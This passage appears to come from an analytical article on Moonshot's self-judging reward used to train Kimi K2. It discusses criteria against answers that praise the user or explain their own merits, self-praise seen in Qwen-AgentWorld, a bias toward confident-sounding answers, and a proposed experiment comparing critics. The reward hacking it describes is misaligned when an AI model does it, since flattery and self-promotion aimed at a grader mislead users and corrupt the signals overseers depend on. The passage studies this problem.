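Moonshot's criteria target some known tricks by discouraging answers that open by praising the user or the question, and answers that explain their own merits. The second rule would penalise self-praise like that seen in Qwen-AgentWorld. But Moonshot acknowledges that its criteria may favour answers that sound confident, even when a question is ambiguous or subjective. Verifiable tasks may not correct this, because they rarely have ambiguous answers.

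Kimi K2 performed well on many benchmarks, so a large-scale training run that includes self-judging can evidently succeed. But the results also reflect the model's size, its pretraining, its training on tool use and its many verifiable tasks. Moonshot does not report results without the self-judging reward, or with a frozen critic. Developers have little reason to publish training methods that failed, so published successes can't be used to estimate how often self-judging works.

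Other researchers could test the central idea on a smaller model by training one policy with a frozen critic, one with a critic that learns from verifiable tasks and one with a critic that learns only from its own judgements. People would then compare the policies' answers to open-ended requests, because higher scores in mathematics would not show that the critic had become a better judge of writing.
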